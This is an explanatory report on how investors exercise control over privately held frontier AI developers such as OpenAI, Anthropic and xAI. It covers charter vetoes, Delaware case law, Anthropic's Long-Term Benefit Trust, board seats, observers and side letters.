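# Investor control rights and contracts at privately held frontier AI developers

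## How investors hold power in a private company

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are the American developers of the AI models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Each grew with money from outside investors as a private company, one whose shares the public cannot buy on a stock exchange. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single funding round at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it published its application to list in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

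Investors who invest on this scale bargain for what lawyers call control rights, as well as a share of the profits. These may include a say in who sits on the board, the power to block certain decisions, regular access to the accounts, or the option to pay in stages. Control rights matter beyond the investors themselves because large investors are among the few outsiders with any formal means of restraining the people who run a leading AI company.

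### Shares, votes and the charter

A share combines a claim on money with a vote, and a company can separate the two in its charter. The charter (formally the certificate of incorporation) is the founding document a company files with the state where it incorporates, most often Delaware. It sets out each class of shares and its votes. Common stock is the basic class, and in a private company its holders are mostly founders and employees. Investors usually buy preferred stock, which has priority in payment and often carries special votes.

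Suppose investors pay $10 billion for preferred stock that they may convert into 20% of the common stock. If a buyer pays $30 billion for the whole company, converting would bring them only $6 billion, so they keep their preferred stock and get their $10 billion back before common stockholders are paid. If the buyer pays $100 billion, they convert and collect $20 billion. At $50 billion, either choice brings them $10 billion. Below that price, holders of preferred and common stock can have different interests in a sale, which is one reason investors ask for separate votes.

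Preferred holders normally vote alongside common holders, with one vote for each common share they could convert into, and vote again as a class on some questions. A charter can set very different terms. When Anthropic listed, Amazon and Google together owned 28% of it, all in non-voting stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). By contrast, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described how the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in Anthropic, held a single share of a special class that let it elect four of the seven directors.

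Investors also have rights under private contracts separate from the charter. An investors' rights agreement gives them information, the option to join later funding rounds and help selling their shares after a listing. In a voting agreement, shareholders agree to elect particular people, or the nominees of particular investors, to the board. A side letter gives one investor terms that the others do not get. Strategic investors, such as cloud and chip companies, also have supply and licensing contracts with the company they fund.

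### What directors decide, and for whom

Delaware law puts the board of directors in charge of a company's affairs. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, authorises new shares and approves the biggest deals. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a short list of fundamental changes, chiefly mergers, the sale of substantially all the assets and amendments to the charter. The list does not include releasing or delaying an AI model, so an investor who objects to a release has to persuade the directors or the executives.

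Even the board's role in decisions about a dangerous model can be unclear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law programme on AI at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he found no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for executives to defer to the board in such cases. OpenAI's risk policy leaves the decision to the chief executive or a person he designates, although a safety committee of the nonprofit parent can halt a release.

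Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own or someone else's interests first. A director chosen by an investor owes the same duties, and so cannot lawfully put that investor's interests first. A shareholder who does not control the company, however, may generally vote out of self-interest.

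OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit ...". This legal structure gives directors more discretion. Delaware courts accept how informed and disinterested directors balance these interests unless no person of sound judgment would approve, so an investor would struggle to win a lawsuit over profits that the board gave up for safety.

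Only shareholders, not the public, can sue over how a public benefit corporation balances profit against its public purpose. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 2% was worth about $17 billion. So while such a company stays private, its largest investors are best placed to enforce its public purpose in court, but they also have the most money at stake in its profits. If the company goes public, the threshold falls to 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

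### Four sources of influence

An investor can influence a private company through a vote, a veto, a promise in a contract, or the ability to withhold future money.

Of these powers, only votes can install new directors, and through them a new chief executive. The power of a class of shares depends on which board seats it can fill, and large investors in AI companies have bought little of this power. Before Anthropic's listing, holders of its voting preferred stock elected one of seven directors, according to loops. At OpenAI, investors elect none, because the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, appoints and removes every director, as Stokel-Walker reported, although others own most of the shares.

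A veto is usually a protective provision, a rule that the company may not take a listed action without the consent of a class of investors. The list typically covers selling the company, issuing shares that would rank ahead of the existing ones, and amending the charter in ways that would harm the class. The holder of a veto can block a merger but cannot start one, and has no say over actions not on the list. Some investors try to fill the gaps with a "no impairment" clause, a general ban on getting around the charter's specific terms. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) warns in the notes to its model charter, *Certificate of Incorporation*, that Delaware courts read such clauses narrowly and that disgruntled minority investors can use them as grounds for a claim.

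A contract between an investor and a company can cover almost anything. Fortune reported that in the October 2025 agreement that accompanied OpenAI's reorganisation, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Neither term depends on how many shares Microsoft owns. However, a contract gives an investor a weaker remedy than the company's charter does. An act that breaks the charter is generally invalid, whereas an act that breaks a contract usually stands and the company owes damages for it. A court will sometimes order the company to do what it promised, but the investor has to sue and wait.

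Investors can exert power without any legal right by withholding money. In September 2026, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investor interest fell short, and OpenAI cut its target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, a valuation at least $150 billion lower, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, relayed reports in early November that OpenAI had raised the first $11 billion.

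Investors can also build the threat into a deal by promising money in tranches, parts that they pay only when a stated condition is met. Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion in the spring of 2026 but held back $35 billion until OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone, Bloomberg reported. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, spread its $30 billion over three payments, according to The Information. A tranche gives the company a strong reason to meet the condition, but it gives the investor much less hold over anything else, because once the company meets it, the investor owes the money even if it has come to dislike the management.

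An investor's refusal to provide more money hurts a company less if it has plenty of cash. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in its October filing. With that much, it could have ignored almost any single investor for some time, but not all of them for long, because it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

### Terms, figures and the difficulty of selling

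A large investor in a private company negotiates the terms of its shares before paying, whereas someone who buys shares on an exchange accepts the existing terms. The large investor also sees budgets and results that the company doesn't make public. Small investors in the same round often get much less information, since companies commonly reserve full information rights for investors with holdings above a set size.

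Private shares carry these privileges but are hard to sell. The company can usually block a transfer, and a holder may have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which many holders can sell at one price. A fund manager who dislikes how a listed company behaves can sell the same afternoon, and if enough others do the same, the falling share price puts pressure on the directors. An investor in OpenAI cannot leave this way, so it has to rely on the rights it secured when it invested. Its bargaining position at that point depended on how many other investors wanted its place in the round.

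### Who owned and who controlled the three companies

Ownership and control are now separate at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation's power over OpenAI's board, for example, does not depend on the size of its stake. OpenAI's *Our structure* put Microsoft's holding after the 2025 reorganisation at roughly 27%, that of employees and other investors at 47%, and the Foundation's at 26%, along with a right to more shares if the price rises far enough. Those percentages are probably out of date. When OpenAI announced its next round in *Scaling AI for everyone*, it valued the Foundation's stake at over $180 billion. That is about 21% of the final valuation of $852 billion, so the Foundation may own less than the 26% that Stokel-Walker still gave in November 2026.

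OpenAI has filed to go public, but so far only confidentially. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had submitted a draft Form S-1, the registration statement a company needs before selling shares to the American public, and that it had not decided when to list, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI confidentially files for potential IPO* (2026). Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026) reports that in September Altman, the chief executive, ruled out listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given concerns about AI safety. By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, EconoTimes reported.

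Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in an offering that raised $81.3 billion. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By then SpaceX owned xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Much less is known about who held xAI's shares, and with what voting rights, than about who held Anthropic's and SpaceX's.

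| Company | Owners in its last private form | Who controlled it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After the October 2025 reorganisation: Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation 26%, employees and other investors 47% | The Foundation, which appoints and removes every director | Private and raising money; draft S-1 with the regulator; expects to list in the first half of 2027 |
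| Anthropic | Google about 14%; Amazon an estimated mid-to-high teens; founders, employees and other investors the rest | A board of seven: four seats for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill, two for common holders, one for voting preferred holders | Listed on Nasdaq; founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
| xAI | Elon Musk and outside investors; exact split unclear | Musk, as founder and chief executive | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 |

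The entry for Anthropic's board describes the board as designed, but one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May 2026, as loops pointed out in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. In Anthropic's last months as a private company, the trust's directors therefore could not outvote the others.

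### Which documents the public can read

A company's charter is a public record, and anyone can order a copy from the state. One blogger obtained Anthropic's current and past charters from Delaware and described them in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. One term depended on the date when the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. The charter could not show whether the board had made that determination, so the blogger relied on press totals of Anthropic's fundraising.

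Most of the contracts around a charter stay private, even though the charter often depends on them. According to loops, the public could not read Anthropic's investors' rights agreement, its voting agreement or the agreement that governs the trust in early October 2026, even though the charter relied on the voting agreement to define "Founders". Earlier versions of the charter had required certain matters to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred holders, but the list of those matters was in a secret agreement, so the public could not tell which decisions needed that approval.

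A private company also does not have to publish a list of its shareholders. "They're not required to make very much public," Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker. Outsiders have to rely on partial information. Fortune (2026) explained in June that Google's stake of roughly 14% in Anthropic was revealed in court documents, while analysts had to infer Amazon's stake from Amazon's own accounts. A table of OpenAI's shareholders that circulated in April 2026 gave SoftBank 11.75% and Altman nothing. The VC Corner discussed the table at length, but its unnamed compilers had labelled it "estimated/reconstructed" and "not an official disclosure", so it is weak evidence for any single figure.

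A company's important contracts become public when it lists, because it has to attach them to its registration statement. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits, which Rijo (2026) went through in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. They include the investors' rights agreement, the trust agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom. The final prospectus put Amazon's stake at 14.6%, close to the lower estimates. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Lichtenberg reported that, according to the prospectus, Amazon would own 23.6% if it converted all of them, although a cap in the contract limits how much it can convert.

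Public filings still leave large gaps. American securities rules let a company black out details that it treats as confidential and that are not material, meaning not important to an investor's decision. Rijo found that Anthropic used this rule to withhold the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the computing capacity tied to Amazon's, and several of the prices at which notes convert. Outsiders would need those numbers to judge how much the conditions constrain the company. A newly listing company also has to file important contracts only if it has yet to perform them or signed them in roughly the past two years, so a side letter from an early funding round that is no longer in force may never become public. OpenAI's contracts are not yet public because the regulator reviews the draft filing in private, and the company need not publish its filing until 15 days before it starts marketing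 the shares.

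## Vetoes written into the charter

A board seat gives an investor only one vote among several, so investors in private companies also ask for the power to veto particular decisions. These vetoes, called protective provisions, are usually written into the charter, which binds everyone who later buys shares as well as those who signed the original deal. In *Why Do VCs Need Protective Provisions Anyway* (2016), the law firm Reed Smith described them as a way for venture investors to take control of decisions that would otherwise belong to managers and directors.

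### How a company asks for consent

To sell a new series of preferred stock that ranks ahead of the existing ones, a company first needs its board's approval. It then asks the existing preferred holders to consent in writing or vote at a meeting. Once the holders of enough shares have agreed, the company files a charter amendment with the state to create the new series, and issues the shares. Otherwise, it has to change the terms or abandon the sale.

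American venture lawyers commonly start from the NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*. Under its 2023 text, the company breaches a protective provision when it carries out a listed act without consent, not when its board votes for the act.

The parties negotiate whose consent is required. The threshold is often more than half of all the preferred stock, according to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, but lead investors sometimes insist that the consenting group include them. This gives a single investor a veto, whatever the size of its stake.

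Investors can also lose their vetoes, which usually lapse when fewer than a set number of preferred shares remain. The NVCA's model includes a "pay-to-play" clause, which converts some or all of an investor's preferred stock into common stock if the investor puts too little money into certain later rounds. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) describes a similar option for investments made in tranches, under which an investor that fails to pay a promised tranche has its earlier shares converted to common stock and loses their protective rights. OpenAI's contracts are not public, so outsiders do not know whether SoftBank or Amazon, which both promised it money in stages, accepted such a penalty. Foley & Lardner also notes that an investor's veto could prevent the company from reaching the milestone that would oblige the investor to pay.

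### The usual list and its gaps

Under the NVCA's model charter, a company needs the preferred holders' consent for:

- dissolving or selling the company, merging it, or converting it to another legal form
- amending the charter or bylaws (in an optional narrower version, only in ways that harm the preferred stock)
- creating or issuing shares that rank equal to or above the existing preferred stock, or authorising more of them
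- paying dividends or buying back shares, apart from routine purchases from departing staff
- borrowing above an agreed sum
- creating or enlarging employee share plans
- setting up subsidiaries that the company does not wholly own, or selling a subsidiary's shares or main assets
- issuing cryptocurrency tokens
- changing the size of the board or the number of votes a director has.

For some items, including borrowing and employee share plans, the model offers a compromise that lets the company go ahead without a shareholder vote if the board approves, including the directors chosen by preferred holders. This protects the investor less because directors, unlike shareholders, are not allowed to refuse out of the investor's self-interest.

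Nearly everything on the list concerns the value and ranking of the investors' shares. The board can dismiss the chief executive, release an AI model, cancel a release or rewrite the safety policy without the preferred holders' consent. It can also sign very large contracts for computing power, because the borrowing item covers only borrowed money and the model charter offers an exception for trade debts and equipment leases. Most of Anthropic's roughly $800 billion of computing commitments would probably not have needed consent under such a list. However, Broadcom agreed to accept notes in place of rent on its chips, which Rijo put at up to $42 billion, and those notes are debt that could have needed consent.

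The veto over a sale has gaps as well. It normally covers mergers and the sale or exclusive licensing of substantially all the company's assets. It probably would not cover publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, since a licence open to everyone is not exclusive. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid for a non-exclusive licence to its models. Inflection carried on as a separate company, so a veto limited to mergers would not have covered the deal.

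Investors can bargain for a longer list of vetoes. The NVCA's notes suggest adding matters that, under its model investors' rights agreement, require the consent of directors chosen by investors. Such lists commonly include hiring and firing senior executives and entering a new line of business. An AI investor could in principle ask for a veto over releasing models above some level of capability, but no public account of the charters of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI describes an investor with one.

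The standard list of vetoes still gives investors indirect influence over matters outside it. A company that must keep raising money will keep needing permission to issue shares, and an investor can ask for something in return. It could as easily ask for a faster product launch as for a safety commitment. This influence is greatest when the company is short of cash and cannot get approval without the investor's vote, which can be worked out from the shareholdings and the voting threshold.

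### Who can block a vote

For example, a company might issue 100 shares of series A preferred stock, 150 of series B and 250 of series C, each with one vote, and sell 150 of the series C shares to one fund. If the charter requires separate consent from a majority of series C, the fund has 60% of the series C votes and can block any action on the list. If the charter counts all preferred stock together, the fund has only 150 of 500 votes, or 30%, and the other holders can approve the action without it.

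An investor can block a vote when the other holders cannot reach the threshold without it. If an investor has 30% of the combined vote, the others have 70%, which is enough for a simple majority or two-thirds but not for 75%. A higher threshold therefore lets investors with smaller stakes block a vote.

Later share sales change the result. If the company sells 500 series D shares to other investors and those shares count in the combined vote, the fund's share of that vote drops from 30% to 15%, too little to block a decision even if approval requires 75%. The fund keeps its veto in the separate series C vote after a series D round, but may lose it if the company sells more series C shares. After a sale of 100 more to others, the fund has only 43% of the series.

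Non-voting stock is not counted, which can help or hurt the fund. If 100 of the fund's 150 shares carry no vote, it has 50 of the 150 remaining series C votes and loses its veto in that series. If instead 200 of the other investors' shares carry no vote, the fund has 150 of the 300 votes in the combined count. The others' 150 votes are one short of a majority, so the fund can block with 30% of the preferred stock.

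| Vote | Votes that count | The fund's share | The others' share | Can the fund block? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Series C alone, majority needed | 250 | 60% | 40% | Yes |
| All preferred, majority needed | 500 | 30% | 70% | No |
| All preferred, 75% needed | 500 | 30% | 70% | Yes |
| All preferred after series D, 75% needed | 1,000 | 15% | 85% | No |
| Series C after a second sale, majority needed | 350 | 43% | 57% | No |
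| Series C, 100 of the fund's shares non-voting, majority needed | 150 | 33% | 67% | No |
| All preferred, 200 of the others' shares non-voting, majority needed | 300 | 50% | 50% | Yes |

Early investors have good reason to ask for separate series votes, and companies to refuse them, because such votes let a holder of most of a small, old series delay a financing many times larger than its investment. A combined vote also favours early investors, though less strongly, because it counts shares rather than dollars. An investor that paid $1 billion when a company was worth $20 billion received 5% of it, while one that paid $10 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion received about 1.2%.

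Delaware law gives even non-voting holders a class vote on a few charter amendments, chiefly those that harm the special rights of their class. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the non-voting public shareholders of Snap, the social media company, had no right to vote on a charter amendment that shielded its officers from some lawsuits, because the ability to sue was not a special right of their class. According to the NVCA's notes, the creation of a new series that outranks existing preferred stock does not generally count as a harmful amendment either, so investors who want to be able to block one need a specific protective provision.

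### How Delaware courts read a veto

Preferred stockholders' special rights must appear clearly in the text of the stock's terms, and courts will not presume them, according to Business Law Today. Companies have therefore often avoided a veto by reaching the forbidden result through a different legal procedure.

The most important examples involve mergers. Many older charters gave preferred holders a vote on amendments that harmed their rights but did not mention mergers, so a company could merge with another and exchange the old preferred stock for something worse without that vote. In a 1989 case over the combination of Warner Communications and Time, the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, held that the preferred holders' right to vote on amendments did not apply because the merger itself had changed their position.

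In *Elliott v. Avatex* (1998), Avatex planned to merge into a subsidiary that had no business of its own and turn its preferred stock into common stock, which would have wiped out the preferred holders' claim to years of unpaid dividends. The charter gave one series of preferred stock a two-thirds vote on harmful changes to its terms, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that these words gave the series a vote on the merger. It kept the rule that preferred rights must be clear and found that the charter's wording met it.

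Investors whose vetoes did not mention mergers continued to lose in court. In *Benchmark v. Vague* (2002), the venture firm Benchmark could veto harmful changes to its preferred stock in Juniper Financial and the issue of new shares that would outrank it. Juniper merged with a subsidiary it had created for the purpose. The merger let Juniper rewrite its charter and raise money from a Canadian bank on terms that ranked ahead of Benchmark. The Court of Chancery refused to stop the merger because Benchmark's veto did not mention mergers. The NVCA's notes cite a similar decision from 2019, in which a company placed a new holding company above itself and turned the preferred stock into common stock of the new parent. The model charter now bars the company from taking a listed action "directly or indirectly", including by merger, conversion or several other procedures.

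Even a clearly worded veto may not undo a deal the company has already made. In *Fletcher v. ION Geophysical* (2010), a company issued notes without the consent of a preferred stockholder, which its charter required. The Court of Chancery left the notes in place because cancelling them might bankrupt the company, while money could compensate the investor. The court later found that the investor could have charged $300,000 for its consent. The decision qualifies the general rule that an act in breach of the charter is invalid.

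The NVCA responded with an optional sentence under which any act done without consent is "null and void ab initio", meaning it never had legal effect. Delaware courts have since declined to weigh the harm to each side where the parties had agreed to such wording. A company may still be able to repair a void act under a procedure in Delaware's corporation law. The wording would matter to an investor in an AI developer, since a court would otherwise hesitate to unwind a financing after the company had spent the money on chips.

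Courts also restrain investors who misuse a veto. In a 2018 case about Basho Technologies, a database company, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the investment firm Georgetown had used its vetoes to cut Basho off from other sources of money. When Basho had nearly run out of cash, Georgetown forced it to accept financing on terms that gave Georgetown control. The court held that Georgetown had controlled Basho for the purposes of that deal and had breached the duties a controller owes to other shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2019.

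Under the Basho ruling, an investor may use its vote in its own interest, to refuse a bad offer or bargain for a better one. Georgetown went further by removing the company's alternatives and then profiting from the company's lack of them. That tactic depends on the company being short of cash.

### What Anthropic's private charters provided

Anthropic amended its charter repeatedly as it raised money. The first version, from 2021, stated the company's public purpose as developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as Willison (2026) pointed out, and later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. Directors must weigh the purpose stated in the charter, so a veto over charter amendments can give investors some say over the company's mission, though none over how the directors apply it to a particular model.

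When Anthropic closed its series C round in 2023, it created the special class of stock that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect directors, along with a board seat for series C and later investors. Anthropic called some of the trust's rights "protective provisions", but these only entitle the trust to notice of certain major actions. For example, the charter in force in June 2024 gave the trust five days' notice before a transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. According to loops, the September 2026 charter also required notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could not forbid the transfer themselves and would have had to act through the directors they had chosen.

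The charter gave other shareholders a say in changes to the trust's powers. The 2024 version provided two ways to approve an amendment to those powers, and both would become harder a year after the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. The blogger who obtained the charter expected the stricter rules to take effect in November 2025.

| Route | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
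| Separate votes, all required | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, a majority of series A, and a majority of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of series A, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| One combined vote | 75% of all general votes | 85% of all general votes |

Both routes excluded non-voting preferred stock, and the combined count also excluded the trust's own shares. Amazon and Google, whose shares carried no votes, therefore had no say in either, despite their large stakes. Their exclusion gave every other shareholder's votes more weight. If 28% of a company's shares carry no vote and the rest carry one each, holders of more than 10.8% of all shares have more than 15% of the votes, enough to block a decision that needs 85%.

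The first route also shows how a separate series vote can give holders of a small series a veto. Anthropic raised only $124 million in its series A round in 2021, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety. Holders of more than half of that series could block a change by the first route, however many billions later investors had put in. They could not block a change by the second route if the holders of 85% of all votes supported it.

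Changing the trust's powers also required the votes of at least 75% of the board, which meant four of the five directors at the time. Once the trust had chosen three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to vote for the change.

It remains unclear whether shareholders could use these thresholds against the trustees' wishes. Anthropic's 2023 announcement described a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders alter the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside lawyers, who helped draft the arrangement, gave the same account in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They wrote that the charter and the trust agreement shared one set of amendment procedures. Yet loops found no clause in the September 2026 charter that would let other shareholders override the trust. The charter let the trust's special share become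 an ordinary one only if the trust consented and several classes of shareholders approved by a supermajority.

The blogger who read the 2024 text had already noticed a related conflict. One article seemed to forbid Anthropic to weaken the trust while its special stock existed, but another listed the votes needed to weaken it. The two could be consistent if the shareholder vote was required in addition to the trust's consent, but then the charter alone would contain no failsafe letting shareholders override the trust. The lawyers' description is the best evidence of what Anthropic intended in 2023. For 2026, loops' suggestion that the override had to be in the separate trust agreement seems the most plausible. Mowshowitz, who read the October 2026 prospectus, concluded that founders and employees together could overrule the trust after the listing, so some form of override evidently survived.

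Shareholders had another, more limited power over the trustees. The trust exists to serve a purpose and has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees ignored it. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement therefore let the company enforce its terms, along with groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. The blogger worried that investors might use this power to undermine the trust. The power doesn't let them rewrite the terms, but the trust's purpose combines profit with humanity's benefit, which leaves a lot of room for dispute in court.

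Anthropic's charter also came to include a limited veto for the director elected by preferred holders (Yasmin Razavi in October 2026). Between the 2023 and 2025 versions, Anthropic added a rule that certain matters could require approval from either that director or 61% of the board. On a five-member board, 61% means four directors, because three are only 60%. The investors' director therefore could not block such a decision alone, but could if one other director also opposed it.

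The same percentage limited the trust, which was entitled to elect three of the five directors. Three votes were enough for ordinary business but one short of the four needed on the listed matters. On a board of seven, the trust's four directors would again be one vote short. The investors' rights agreement listed these matters. If they included dismissing the chief executive, the trust's directors could not have done so without the support of a director the trust had not chosen.

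By September 2026 the charter no longer contained the 61% rule. The investors' director kept a smaller role, related to anti-dilution protection. This protection gives preferred holders more common stock on conversion if the company later issues shares for less than they paid. Some share issues, such as those under new employee option plans, were exempt from it only if that director approved them. Without her approval, Anthropic could still issue the shares but might have to give the preferred holders a better conversion rate.

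The rule's removal may mean that investors gave up a veto, or that Anthropic moved it into a contract. loops thought the investors' rights agreement probably still gave the director some powers. Anthropic did not have to explain the change. It came as the company was preparing to list its shares and, according to The Information, asking shareholders to approve voting control for its founders.

### When the veto is in a contract instead

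A veto in a private contract is easier to create than one in the charter, because the board can approve a contract by itself, while a charter amendment generally needs a shareholder vote. For much of 2024, it was unclear how far Delaware law allowed boards to grant vetoes by contract.

The doubt arose from a 2014 agreement between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder, Ken Moelis, that required his approval for most of the company's decisions. A pension fund that owned shares sued, and in February 2024 the Court of Chancery held the approval rights void (Mondaq, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision*). The court relied on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, under which the board manages the company unless the law or the charter provides otherwise. It accepted that the same rights would have been valid in the charter, according to Cooley's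 *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026).

The ruling worried private investors, whose contracts often contain vetoes of this kind. The NVCA revised its model documents in response. *NVCA Updates Model Legal Documents to Address Moelis Ruling* describes the changes, which include a recommendation that investors who want particular board committees write that requirement into the charter.

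Delaware's legislature then changed the law. Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a company promise current or future shareholders by contract that it will not take specified actions, or will take them only with someone else's consent. The board must set the minimum that the company receives in return, which can be as little as a shareholder's promise to do or not do something. Supporters argued that the change restored certainty to a common practice. Dozens of law professors objected that it let directors sign away much of their authority without asking the other shareholders.

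Under the statute, a company still cannot make an enforceable promise that conflicts with its charter or that Delaware law would forbid in a charter. For instance, a contract with an investor could not take away the trust's right under Anthropic's charter to elect directors. Directors also remain answerable to shareholders for deciding to sign contracts with investors.

According to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*, the new law did not apply to the Moelis lawsuit, so the appeal went ahead under the old rules. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision because the pension fund had sued too late. The court reasoned that the contract was at most voidable because the company could have adopted the same approval rights through a charter amendment, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*. A void act can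 never take effect, but a shareholder who wants to cancel a voidable one must act promptly. The court used three years from signing as a guide, and the fund had waited about nine. The court did not decide whether the approval rights were valid under the old law, and it avoided interpreting section 122(18), according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026).

Together, the statute and the ruling make private vetoes safer for investors. A Delaware AI developer could now promise an investor, in a confidential contract, that it will not release a certain kind of model or replace its chief executive without the investor's consent. Other shareholders would have a limited time to challenge the contract, though a court might allow more time if they had no way of knowing it existed. Moelis, by contrast, had disclosed its agreement when it listed in 2014.

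## Board seats, observers and side letters

A veto lets an investor stop a decision that managers have already made. An investor's nominee on the board can hear about the decision earlier, argue over it and vote on it. But few investors in the leading AI developers have had a board seat. Most have relied on weaker arrangements, such as observers, meetings with management, and confidential letters promising information or a place in the next funding round.

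### What one seat could do at Anthropic

Anthropic said it gave investors a board seat in 2023 so that their perspectives would be "directly represented". Holders of voting preferred stock filled the seat with Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, the venture firm that led that year's series C round. Common holders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The trust's four directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; Jay Kreps, a technology executive; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. loops inferred by process of elimination that the trust had chosen Liddell.

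With all seven seats filled, the trust's directors could carry any ordinary motion by four votes to three if they agreed, so Razavi's vote mattered only when they disagreed. After Kreps left in May 2026, and for the last months before the listing, Razavi, the only director chosen by investors, held the deciding vote whenever the founders opposed all three remaining trust directors. Razavi could side with the founders to produce a tie, which Dario Amodei could break, or side with the trust's directors and defeat the founders by four votes to two. No such split is publicly known.

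A board seat is usually worth more to an investor for the information it brings than for the vote. Directors receive the board's papers, question executives before plans are final, and may inspect the company's books for any purpose related to their role. Delaware's Court of Chancery has held that a fund may generally see what its nominee sees if everyone understands that the director represents the fund.

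The seat also belonged to a class of shareholders whose interests could differ. A fund that bought shares when Anthropic was worth a few billion dollars could profit from a sale or listing at a price that would leave the newest investors with a loss. Amazon and Google, the largest outside shareholders, had no say in who held the seat because their stock carried no votes.

### Boards that investors cannot outvote

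OpenAI's investors elect no directors because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board. Microsoft, however, once had the right to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority studied the companies' contracts, and according to its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft held this right under agreements signed in 2019 and 2021. Microsoft never used it, and the agreements that accompanied its $10 billion investment in January 2023 did not include it. Microsoft's formal role in OpenAI's governance therefore shrank as its investment grew from $1 billion to $13 billion.

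A single Microsoft director could not have controlled the nonprofit's board and would have owed duties to the nonprofit, but the seat might have given Microsoft some warning of what the board was considering. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft learned of it less than an hour before the public announcement.

A company can also give investors board seats but let another director outvote them. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer that raised about $2 billion in 2025. The Information reported that she has as many votes on its board as there are directors, plus one. On a board of five, she would have six votes and the other four directors would have one each, so they could not outvote her. Delaware law allows this if it is in the company's charter.

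Under those terms, a director appointed by an investor would get information and could try to persuade Murati, but could not form a majority without her. The other directors could not dismiss her as chief executive unless the charter limited her extra votes on that question. Investors accepted these terms before the company had released a product, which shows how little control they could demand from a well-known founder in 2025.

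### Observers and Microsoft's seat at OpenAI

An investor that cannot get a board seat may ask for an observer, who attends board meetings and reads the board papers but does not vote. The NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement*, a companion to its model charter, lets an investor send an observer to every meeting as long as it owns a set number of shares. The company must send the observer everything it sends the directors.

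The company can, however, withhold papers from an observer or ask the observer to leave to protect legal advice, trade secrets or highly confidential information, to avoid competitive harm, or because the investor has a conflict of interest in the subject. An optional clause lets the company exclude a competitor's observer completely. These exceptions seldom matter to an ordinary venture fund, but they could cover most of what a strategic investor wants to hear, such as plans for the next model or talks with a rival cloud company.

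Unlike directors, observers generally do not owe the company a duty of loyalty, so they can openly argue for the investor's interests. They have much less power than directors to advance those interests, however. Their duty to keep the company's secrets comes from a contract.

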